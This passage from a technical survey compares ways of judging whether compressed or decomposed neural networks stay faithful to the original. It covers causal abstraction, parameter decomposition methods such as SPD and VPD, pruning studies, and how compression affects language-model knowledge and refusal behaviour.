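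The theorem also states that the decision about each certified component cannot change, which doesn't follow. Suppose a search algorithm includes a neuron unless the dataset contains one particular photograph. Without the photograph, 100% of copies include the neuron. Adding the photograph lowers that share to 60%, so the decision changes from "in" to "undecided". The calculation shows only that most copies would still include the neuron.

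Stability is also different from agreement with the network. An algorithm that always returned the same ten neurons would be stable even if those neurons did nothing. In the experiments, the certified circuits often disagreed with the network. Anani and colleagues made a separate circuit for each of 100 classes and tested it on images of that class. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, the whole network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the two disagreed on at least 87% of the images.

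Anani and colleagues count this as a success, because they want a circuit to capture a concept, such as a crocodile, without the network's misleading associations. But a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on this test, since all its images show crocodiles. Recognising a class also means rejecting everything else, as with the class-wise modules of Pan and Rajan. If the network relies on misleading associations, a circuit that omits them is a poor explanation of the network's answers.

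The method's practical advantage is that it scales to larger networks. It needs no verifier, and it takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search because it can reuse most of the computation between copies. Anani and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 and to standard image networks much larger than those Hadad and colleagues used.

### Matching an algorithm step by step

Even a faithful and stable circuit shows only which parts matter, not what they compute. Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening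 on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms always has the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

The standard test for this is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the algorithm takes four bits as input and has three steps. B₁ records whether the first two bits match, B₂ records whether the last two match, and the answer is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

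On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm's answer is 0. Replacing B₁ with its value on the input 1, 0, 0, 0, where the first pair doesn't match, makes B₁ and B₂ equal and changes the answer to 1. In the neural network, two units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), represent B₁, since they are equal exactly when the first two bits match. If the network implements the algorithm, copying these two units' values from the second input must also change its answer to 1. For every pair of inputs, the network and the algorithm must give the same answer after the corresponding replacement.

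This test can distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. Another algorithm might compute the answer directly from the four bits and store it as D₂. It might also record in D₁ whether the first pair matches, but never use D₁. Swapping D₁ would not change the answer, whereas swapping B₁ does.

The distinction disappears if the translation is too free. Suppose D₁ represents B₁, and "D₁ equals D₂" represents B₂. To change B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed, we must also change D₂, which changes the answer. The second algorithm then counts as an implementation of the first. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, prevents this by giving each variable of the algorithm a separate group of units. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

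Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate units, so constructive abstraction is often too strict. A layer might store p + q in one unit and p − q in another, so neither unit holds p. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the layer's values into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back and run the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of answers that match on new pairs of inputs. Most researchers allow only rotations, which would be enough to separate p and q in the example above.

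### When any network fits any algorithm

The definition allows maps other than rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs produce different values in each layer, that each layer can produce every possible answer, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

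Under these assumptions, the map can act as a lookup table. Because a layer's values identify the input, the map can compute the algorithm's variables from them and write these into separate coordinates, even if the network never computes them. A swap usually produces a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. The map can convert this combination back into any layer values that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, so the test provides no information about the network.

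Experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. Sutter and colleagues compared language models on the task of choosing between two names with a simple algorithm that first works out the order in which the names appear. With neural networks as alignment maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. They also followed a model with 410 million parameters through its training. It began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout.

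One reply is that a map should also work on cases it was not trained on. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. The requirement is sensible, but how strict it is depends on how different the new cases are. The maps that scored 100% on untrained models had also passed a test on new sentences, though not on new names.

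Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the training experiment, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because linear maps may miss real mechanisms and unrestricted maps can find mechanisms that aren't there.

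### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can make a network appear to have mechanisms it lacks. Its example is a language model that stores the gender of a sentence's subject in a unit with no outgoing connections, so gender cannot affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

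The gender unit, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the other direction, n, makes the verb plural when it is positive. If n is −0.5 for both subjects, both take a singular verb. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives u = (g + n)/√2 and v = (g − n)/√2. If we then give the sentence about the man the value of u from the sentence about the woman and convert back, n becomes 0.5 and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb, but the rotation has turned a difference in g into a change in n.

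Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can always do this if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, even if the model never connects the two. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can do it too. The proof extends a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues about directions that have no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied to that argument that an intervention can use such directions and still be faithful. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead attribute the fault to joining two directions that the model uses independently, though they admit that "independently" is hard to define for a deep network.

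The other main case was a plausible hypothesis, unlike the idea that gender determines whether a verb is plural. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and an established benchmark suggests that it might use a "carry the one" variable. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded, which could have meant that the variable was there all along.

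Further tests suggested that the signal was not a real carry. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The signal could also change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do. When the researchers removed both directions from the layer, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing random pairs of directions.

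The last test, ablation, shows whether the model needs a direction, whereas a successful interchange intervention shows only that the direction can control the answer. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the small drop in performance after ablation as strong evidence that the model does not use these directions for addition, but not as proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

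## Splitting the parameters into components that can be removed in any combination

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into components and makes ablation part of the search for them. On each input, all but a few components must be removable without changing the output. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for components in the weights because training stores everything the network learns there. The fact that the sky is blue, for example, may be spread over several neurons and layers, but they expect it to correspond to a single direction in the space of all the weights. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

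In the current methods, each piece is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ. It measures how much of the direction v its input contains and outputs u multiplied by that amount. If v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3), the input (2, 5) becomes (0, 6). Each weight matrix is a sum of such pieces, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives the example of a toy network that compresses five features into two numbers and then recovers them. Each matrix could be split into two pieces, but most inputs would need both. With five pieces, one per feature, an input with a single feature usually needs only one, because a ReLU removes the small errors that the other pieces cause.

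### Two kinds of faithfulness

Parameter faithfulness means that the pieces sum to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues guarantee this by adding the remainder, Δ = W − Σ uvᵀ, as an extra piece. The decomposed network then computes the same function as the original when all the pieces are present. Braun and colleagues point out that matching the weights is stricter than matching the behaviour, because networks with different weights can behave alike. But faithfulness doesn't otherwise restrict the pieces, so a weight of 3 can be split into 3 + 2 − 2 or into 100 − 97.

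For each input, the method labels some pieces as needed. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the network to reproduce the original output when any combination of the other pieces is fully or partly removed.

Removing all the unneeded pieces at once isn't a sufficient test, because their errors can cancel. Suppose a logit is 3x, and a decomposition splits the weight into 3, 2 and −2 and labels only the first as needed. Removing the other two together leaves 3x, so the decomposition passes. But removing only the −2 gives 5x, and removing only the 2 gives x. If unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination, both extra pieces count as needed whenever x isn't zero. The method penalises needed pieces, so a decomposition without the pair scores better.

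The weaker test also rewards decompositions with pieces invented to fit particular inputs. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes a layer that returns a two-dimensional input unchanged. A sound decomposition has one piece for each coordinate, and most inputs need both. If the inputs always point in one of four directions, 45 degrees apart, a decomposition with invented pieces can have one for each direction, so that each input needs only one. Together the four pieces would double every input, so the decomposition also includes filler pieces that subtract the input once.

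This decomposition gives the right answer with all its pieces or with only the needed piece, but it fails when the needed piece is kept with only some of the others. On the input (1, 1), keeping the needed piece and the piece for the horizontal direction gives (2, 1).

Bushnaq and colleagues want to rule out such cases so they can combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of the whole network. If one set of pieces explains one input and a second set explains another, the two sets together should work on both inputs. In the dishonest decomposition, combining the pieces for two neighbouring directions gives the wrong output on both.

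### From attributions to an adversary

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), tested only one subset per input. It used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output, ran the k highest-ranked components without the rest, and trained them to match the original. Braun and colleagues used APD to recover the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but each component took as much memory as the whole network, and users had to choose k in advance. According to a summary in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, the results took a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together, probably because k was fixed.

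Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced the rank-one pieces and replaced k with a learned prediction. For each input, small networks predict every piece's causal importance g, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Their method, SPD, then multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A needed piece always keeps its full strength, while an unneeded one can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. In the example with weights 3, 2 and −2, random masks would produce an average error of two thirds of x, so training would notice the problem. SPD can't try every mask, because there are infinitely many, but one random sample per training step was enough for toy networks. It also recovered the mechanisms of two toy networks that had been too difficult for APD.

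When there are many pieces, random masks rarely approach the worst case. Suppose a decomposition contains 100 cancelling pairs, and in each pair one piece raises a logit by 0.02 and the other lowers it by 0.02. Random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.08, because the errors of different pairs mostly offset each other. Keeping every positive piece and removing every negative one shifts it by 2. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the masks that do the most damage.

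### The five terms of the loss

VPD trains the pieces and the importance predictor together to minimise

½·L_random + ½·L_adversarial + 0.0002·L_importance + 0.0001·L_frequency + 10⁷·L_remainder.

1. For L_random, VPD picks some of the weight matrices, applies random masks to their pieces and runs the network. The loss is the KL divergence between the original's output probabilities and the masked network's.

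2. L_adversarial is the same divergence, but gradient ascent chooses r to make it as large as possible. To save time, the search takes only three steps per training step and continues from where it stopped on the previous batch.

3. L_importance adds up gᵖ over all the pieces, averaged over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which gradually turns the sum into something closer to a count of needed pieces. An importance of 0.01 costs 0.0001 when p is 2 but 0.16 when p is 0.4.

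4. L_frequency multiplies each piece's cost by a logarithm that grows with how often the batch needs it. Before averaging, a piece with an importance of 1 on 100 tokens costs 100 × log₂(101), or 666. Two pieces needed on 50 tokens each cost 567 in total. This encourages VPD to split a piece that does two unrelated jobs, which L_importance alone would not.

5. L_remainder is the mean squared size of the entries of Δ. VPD always treats the remainder as unneeded, so it must not contain anything that affects the output.

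Only the first two terms test mechanistic faithfulness, and they test it only for the masks that VPD tries.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters. They did not decompose the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 remained in use. On average, it labelled 205 of these, or 2.1%, as needed at each token.

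The table shows each version's loss, which is the average negative log-probability it gave to the correct next token. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
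| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the components with some importance raised perplexity from 15.0 to 18.9. Random masks did less damage than removing all the other components, which suggests that the components judged unimportant still helped the model's predictions somewhat.

The adversarial results are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging masks on 128 passages of 512 tokens, using the same masks for every passage, and measured the KL divergence from the original.

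| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

In a separate evaluation, random masks on some of the matrices gave a divergence of 0.24. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the search made the model worse than uniform guessing by weakening only pieces that VPD had labelled as unneeded. The decomposition does not meet the strict definition of mechanistic faithfulness, and Bushnaq and colleagues list this among its limitations.

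The importance predictor makes these failures more worrying. It has roughly 540 million parameters, judging by its listed dimensions, which is about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It takes the model's internal activations as input and selects components separately for each token, so it could do some of the computation itself, as in the dishonest four-direction example. The random and adversarial masks are the main safeguard against this.

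### How much robustness to require

Requiring robustness to every combination of removals may be too strict. A network can store more circuits than it has neurons, but the circuits that an input doesn't use then add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each move a logit by 0.001, up or down at random. Together they typically move it by about 0.1, which the network can tolerate. An adversary who removes all the circuits that push the logit down would raise it by about 5, even though Bushnaq and colleagues would still call these circuits unneeded.

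This is why they make the adversary use the same masks on many passages. Noise that pushes a logit up in one passage may push it down in another, so shared masks can't exploit it everywhere, whereas a real flaw, such as a cancelling pair, can do damage on many inputs at once. Even with shared masks, they admit that they have no satisfying answer to how long the search should run. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals researchers might realistically make. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, needs to know that removing the biology pieces won't change how the model behaves on other texts. That seems sensible for editing a model, although a claim of faithfulness would then have to state which removals it covers.

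An adversarial search gives stronger evidence than random sampling because it deliberately looks for failures. At a typical token, there are about 10²⁹⁴⁰ ways to keep or remove the unneeded pieces, even without partial removal, so random samples are very unlikely to include the most damaging ones. But a search can establish only that the worst error is at least as large as the one it found. Stopping after 20 steps would have given a divergence of 0.83, when the worst case was at least 40. A proof would need an upper bound on the error for all permitted masks. A sound verifier can provide such a bound, but the equivalence verifiers described earlier don't handle transformers.

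When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD, they wrote that their results cast some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which use random substitutions or remove as much as possible. The criticism is fair, since a circuit that works with everything else removed may fail when some of the rest is restored. It also applies to their own components, which fail under a longer search.

### Comparison with transcoders

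A transcoder is a substitute for a feed-forward layer. It has many more units than the original layer, but only a few are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers of their model either with transcoders or with the pieces labelled as needed by VPD. For a given number of active parts, the VPD pieces raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting the parts.

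This comparison favoured VPD, because VPD was trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer separately. When transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD lost its lead. In one test, the best transcoders with 16 active units per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

However, those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they had trained in. Each had trained with the original model's activity as its input, and when they instead received the output of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both conditions, and when only one layer was replaced at a time. Transcoders trained on each other's output did badly when given the original model's activity, apparently because they had learned to correct each other's errors instead of copying the layers.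 VPD's stability is good evidence that its pieces are closer to the original computation, even though it doesn't always give the lowest loss.

VPD also seems less prone than transcoders to producing ever narrower components. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the usual number, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the figure above). Transcoders used nearly all the units available.

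Runs with different random seeds produce different pieces, though. On average, a piece and its closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, finding one doesn't show that its pieces are the network's only real mechanisms.

### Outside tests and objections

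The main independent test used SPD, without an adversary. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a two-layer transformer to find an earlier copy of a marker and repeat the token that had followed it. SPD recovered the expected two steps. Five of the six matrices needed only one piece each, and the sixth needed 11. The decomposed model's output diverged from the original's by only 0.0001, but its first-layer attention pattern diverged by 0.385. This is probably because the task depends on that layer's attention at only one position. At the other positions, SPD had removed the pieces that direct attention, so attention spread evenly.

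Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT-2, using only two sentences about the sports Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. SPD found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on unrelated facts. Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, the unused pieces can take on computations that the original never performed. They tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time. They describe their evaluation as qualitative, and it relies mainly on ablation.

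*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a follow-up from Goodfire, the company behind VPD, tested whether the pieces are useful for editing. It reports that changing the strength of a single piece reduced the 67-million-parameter model's predictions of German text to chance. This took about four tokens of German and barely affected English, French or Spanish. LoRA, a standard way to adjust a model by training small additions to its weights, needed 32 tokens and often damaged the other languages. The author acknowledges that the comparison overstates VPD's advantage, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text. The edit also damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the "German" piece was not purely German. When a reader asked whether an older method, the sparse autoencoder, would have done as well, the author replied that this would be hard to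 test fairly.

Another reader questioned the assumption that each piece is needed only occasionally, arguing that the circuits that matter most for safety, such as those that might support deception, could be active on a large share of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD can find frequently needed pieces, including two that direct attention to recent tokens and are needed almost everywhere. They conceded that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

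## Which inputs should count?

Most of these definitions differ mainly in which inputs they count: those that occur in use, every input in a stated set, those that the reference network classifies confidently, or those near its decision boundary. Two people who count different inputs can therefore disagree about whether the same compressed network preserves the original's behaviour.

### Which definitions imply which

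Exact equivalence implies both epsilon-equivalence and top-1 equivalence, but neither of these two implies the other. The shifted network stays within 0.02 of its reference and still changes the predicted class on some inputs. Doubling both of the reference network's logits never changes the predicted class, but it moves the logits by up to 1.

If two networks are top-1 equivalent on a set, their disagreement rate is zero under any distribution over that set. The reverse doesn't hold, because the spiked network also has a disagreement rate of zero under a distribution that never produces inputs that reach the spike.

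If a change in the input distribution makes no input more than k times as likely as before, the inputs on which the networks disagree become at most k times as likely in total. For example, when k is 5, a disagreement rate of 1% can rise to at most 5%.

Two networks' disagreement rate is at least the difference between their accuracies, because only the inputs on which they disagree can make their accuracies differ. The rate is at most the sum of their error rates, because at least one network is wrong wherever they disagree, as Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. If both networks have accuracy a, they can disagree on up to 2(1 − a) of inputs. They reach this limit when they never make a mistake on the same input, which is possible only if a is at least one half.

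Real networks with similar accuracy can reach about half the maximum possible disagreement. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same image classifier several times on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was always about 91.7%, so two copies could disagree on up to 16.7% of the test images, and pairs actually disagreed on 8.0%. Klabunde and colleagues describe a measure that rescales the disagreement rate so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1, which here gives about 0.48.

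The earlier limit on disagreement in the boundary band applies to any group of inputs. The disagreement rate within a group is at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of inputs, because the overall rate already counts the group's disagreements. This limit is weak for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of inputs, the two networks could disagree on every input in it and have an overall disagreement rate of 1%.

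Under confidence-based equivalence, the two networks can disagree only on inputs where the reference network's confidence is below δ, so the disagreement rate is at most the share of such inputs. Testing the networks on those inputs can tighten this bound. If 20% of inputs fall below δ and the networks disagree on at most 10% of those, the overall disagreement rate is at most 2%.

### The example networks against each definition

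The inputs are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and equivalence has to hold on that whole range.

| Definition | Reference | Shifted | Spiked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Disagreement rate | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Exact equivalence | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Epsilon-equivalence | Holds for every ε | Holds for ε = 0.02 | Holds only for ε above 0.4 |
| Top-1 equivalence | Holds | Fails | Fails |
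| Confidence-based equivalence | Covers all inputs | Covers up to 96% of inputs | Covers up to 18% of inputs |
| ε-γ similarity, ε = 0.01 | Holds for every γ | Fails for every γ | Holds for γ just under 99% |
| Boundary disagreement, τ = 0.05 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The shifted network does better on accuracy, epsilon-equivalence and confidence-based equivalence, and the spiked network does better on disagreement rate, ε-γ similarity and boundary disagreement. The table omits the definitions for circuits and parameter components because they depend on how a network computes its logits, which the logits alone don't determine.

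### Where pruned classifiers change their answers

The choice of inputs matters more because pruning doesn't change answers at random. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found this in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* by comparing the most common answers of 30 unpruned image classifiers with those of 30 pruned ones, at several levels of pruning.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6% and changed the most common answer on 10.3% of the images. These images were already hard for an unpruned classifier, which got only 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They found several objects in 59% of the affected images and 40% of the others. So some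 of the changes were on images that have no single right answer.

Pruning probably didn't cause all of these changes. Answers changed on 4.0% of the images when the weights were stored as 16-bit numbers, which barely alters a network, slightly more than when 30% of the weights were removed (3.6%). So some of the difference between two groups of 30 classifiers probably comes from chance in training. Hooker and colleagues also trained the pruned classifiers from scratch, so the study doesn't compare a reference network with its own compressed version.

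In the study of text classifiers described earlier, Tropeano and colleagues used the same approach with eight pruning methods, five levels of pruning and two types of network, in 9,840 training runs. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, their most accurate method changed BERT's majority answer on 3% of sentence pairs after removing 20% of the weights, 13% after removing 90% and 28% after removing 99%. For the BiLSTM, an older type of network, the share stayed at 5% to 6% between 20% and 90% pruning, which also suggests that retraining caused many of the changes, whatever the amount of pruning.

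For BERT on this task, the affected texts were at most about 3% harder to read and 2% longer than average. They stood out much more for their influence on training, which Tropeano and colleagues measured by how far the model's predictions were from the correct labels. The pruned and unpruned BERT models disagreed on as many as 80% to 100% of the most influential training examples.

Pruning also harms accuracy more on unfamiliar data. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) measured what share of a network's weights could be removed before accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the share was 98% for two different networks. On images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, it was 96% for one of them but only 81% for the other, a difference that a test on ordinary images would not have shown. With some kinds of noise, almost no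 weights could be removed from a third network without exceeding the half-point limit.

Training on some of the corruptions restored much of the lost room for pruning, but the test corruptions were of the same broad types as the training ones. Liebenwein and colleagues also found that pruned networks matched their parent's answers on noisy images more often than a separately trained network did. A pruned network can therefore remain a fairly close copy of its parent and still lose more accuracy than it does when the data change.

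### What compressed language models lose first

For language models, the same question is which knowledge and skills compression removes first. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight language models in seven ways, including Wanda, SparseGPT, 4-bit to 2-bit quantization and random noise, and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks. Within each model, the tasks failed in much the same order under compression as under random damage, with a median correlation of 0.875.

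Tasks with small margins failed first, where a task's margin is the average gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the best wrong option. The rank correlation between a task's margin and how long the task survived was between 0.58 and 0.73 in every model. Within a task, facts with rare answers failed first. For capital cities, how long a fact survived had a median rank correlation of 0.42 with how often the country and its capital appear together in a large collection of text.

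These results partly support the idea of looking at inputs near the decision boundary. But margins poorly predicted which individual facts a model would lose. Among capital cities and science questions that the original model answered correctly, the correlation between a fact's margin and its survival under compression was only 0.09 to 0.13. Whether the fact had survived random damage was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71.

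Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, reached the opposite conclusion about rare facts. They applied 11 compression methods to three language models and found that accuracy usually fell by a larger proportion on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones. With one kind of pruning, the share of the original accuracy that the models kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher on obscure subjects than on average.

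Wang and Bagci attribute the conflict to how Wu and colleagues grouped the questions. In the question "What is the capital of France?", the subject is France but the answer is Paris. In Wang and Bagci's data, the frequency of the capital predicted survival when they held the frequency of the country constant, but not the other way round. They also object that Wu and colleagues included facts the original model didn't know, which can distort the comparison if some correct answers are lucky guesses. For example, a model might correctly answer 650 questions about popular subjects and 100 about obscure ones, with 50 of the correct answers in each group being lucky guesses. If compression erases half the real knowledge and leaves the lucky guesses unchanged, the model keeps 54% of its correct answers on popular subjects and 75% on obscure ones.

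Wu and colleagues also looked only at questions the original model had answered correctly, so the second objection doesn't settle the matter. In one mild case of layer removal, the model lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of the rest, though this pattern was less consistent on their other dataset. How the questions were grouped seems the better explanation. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that pruned models lose specialised, rarely mentioned knowledge faster than broad academic knowledge.

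Comparisons between skills need similar care. *UniComp* (2026) reports that Wanda preserved 84% of one model's score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning, and that pruning also sharply reduced scores in other languages. The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so a model could keep part of its score by guessing. When Wang and Bagci corrected 13 published rankings for guessing, or compared tasks in the same format, nine of the reported differences shrank, vanished or reversed. Their own results cover only short answers, and longer tasks such as programming did not rank consistently.

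### Inputs that matter for safety

A safety test result can also look better than it is if nobody corrects for chance. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between two and seven layers from four small language models. They scored each model by averaging the share of 100 unsafe requests it refused and the share of 100 harmless requests it answered, so a model that refuses everything, or answers everything, scores 0.5.

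One model's score fell from 0.83 to about 0.62, so it kept 75% of its original score but only 39% of its margin above 0.5. Across the four models, between 29% and 64% of that margin remained. Scores for mathematics and function calling (using software tools in the correct format) fell further, to at most 7% of their original values. These figures are from before any retraining. The refusal test only looked for set phrases at the start of an answer, so a garbled reply to an unsafe request would count as a failure to refuse.

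How much safety a model loses depends on which parts pruning removes. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters can compromise its safety. The paper's method is designed to detect harmful prompts and protect the parts of the model involved in refusing them. With the same amount of compute, it gave refusal rates up to 50% higher than those of an otherwise similar pruning method.

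### What each side can reply

People who use a test distribution can object that a guarantee for every input may fail because of an input that nobody will ever send. Most possible combinations of pixel values look like static, and two networks that label static differently may be equally useful. The objection is strong when the guarantee must cover every possible image, but weaker when engineers can describe the inputs physically, as with the distances and speeds in a collision avoidance system.

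Defenders of worst-case definitions can add that an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose compression makes a model comply with 1% of the harmful requests it used to refuse. Someone who tries 100 unrelated requests has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works.

Averages can also hide harm to a particular group. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model preferred the stereotypical reading of sentences about occupations. One form of 3-bit quantization raised this rate by about six percentage points for sentences about men and lowered it by about four for sentences about women, while the average barely changed. Averages over components have the same weakness. In the one decomposition that met the full contract of Lee and colleagues, the combined network disagreed with its reference on 5.2% of low-margin inputs, but the component for one class had a disagreement rate of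 50.7% on its own.

The reply is to measure each group separately, which needs no new definition. This works if someone has already thought of the group. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) lists several groups that earlier studies identified, including rare examples, long texts and less widely used languages.

A different problem with a boundary criterion is that it gives most weight to inputs on which the reference network is unreliable. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that copies of the same classifier disagreed more often on images they misclassified. Requiring a compressed network to reproduce such answers may preserve the effects of chance in training. Lee and colleagues can reply that differences are most likely to appear at the boundary, because a classifier's answers change there. This is a good reason to search the boundary first, but not to treat a change there as more serious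 than a change in a confident answer.

Confidence-based equivalence avoids this problem by relying on the reference network's confidence. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge this reliance and point to training methods that bring a network's confidence closer to its real accuracy. Without such training, the definition may require preserving the reference network's confident mistakes but not its correct, low-confidence answers. For example, a network could easily diagnose a rare disease correctly but with low confidence.

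### Measurements that would decide

For a given use, an evaluator can first run both networks on inputs from that use and record where they disagree, which doesn't require correct answers. The evaluator then needs correct answers only for the disagreements, because the other inputs can't affect the difference in accuracy. If the networks disagree on 200 of 10,000 inputs, only those 200 need labels.

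Accuracy is probably an adequate standard for a user who only needs the task done if nearly all the disagreements between the two networks involve low-confidence answers and the networks are right about equally often on them. If many of the disagreements involve confident answers that used to be right, the user needs a limit on changes to confident answers, which a boundary test doesn't provide. A user who needs the same answers as before, right or wrong, should use the disagreement rate.

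When errors on a rare group of inputs would be especially serious, the group needs its own sample. If the two networks agree on every one of about 300 inputs sampled from the group, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of the group. If the group makes up 0.1% of ordinary inputs, a random sample of ordinary inputs would need about 300,000 to include that many from the group.

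Wang and Bagci's results could help users decide which tasks to test most closely. They used four tasks to estimate the overall damage to a compressed model, then used that estimate to predict its accuracy on the other 12. The typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every task declined equally. These predictions are too imprecise to replace testing, but they can suggest where large losses are likely.

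If the inputs may change in ways nobody can describe, no sample of them can show whether behaviour is preserved. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning in that case. A proof could cover every input the system could receive, but such proofs are so far available only for small networks.

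## Can components be both faithful and distinct?

A decomposition is informative only if its components differ from one another, and it isn't obvious that trained networks have such components. Lee and colleagues tested whether they do with SAVED, their method for learning a separate set of units for each class.

### One success among several failures

The contract allowed a decomposition at most 10% disagreement on low-margin inputs, after correction for sampling error, and no overlap above 0.5. It also required dropping at least 30% of the units from every component, and SAVED dropped half.

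The table shows the results for a small BERT model. Mutual-information pruning keeps the units whose activity reveals most about the label.

| Data | Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | SAVED | 5.21% | 0.3629 | Passed |
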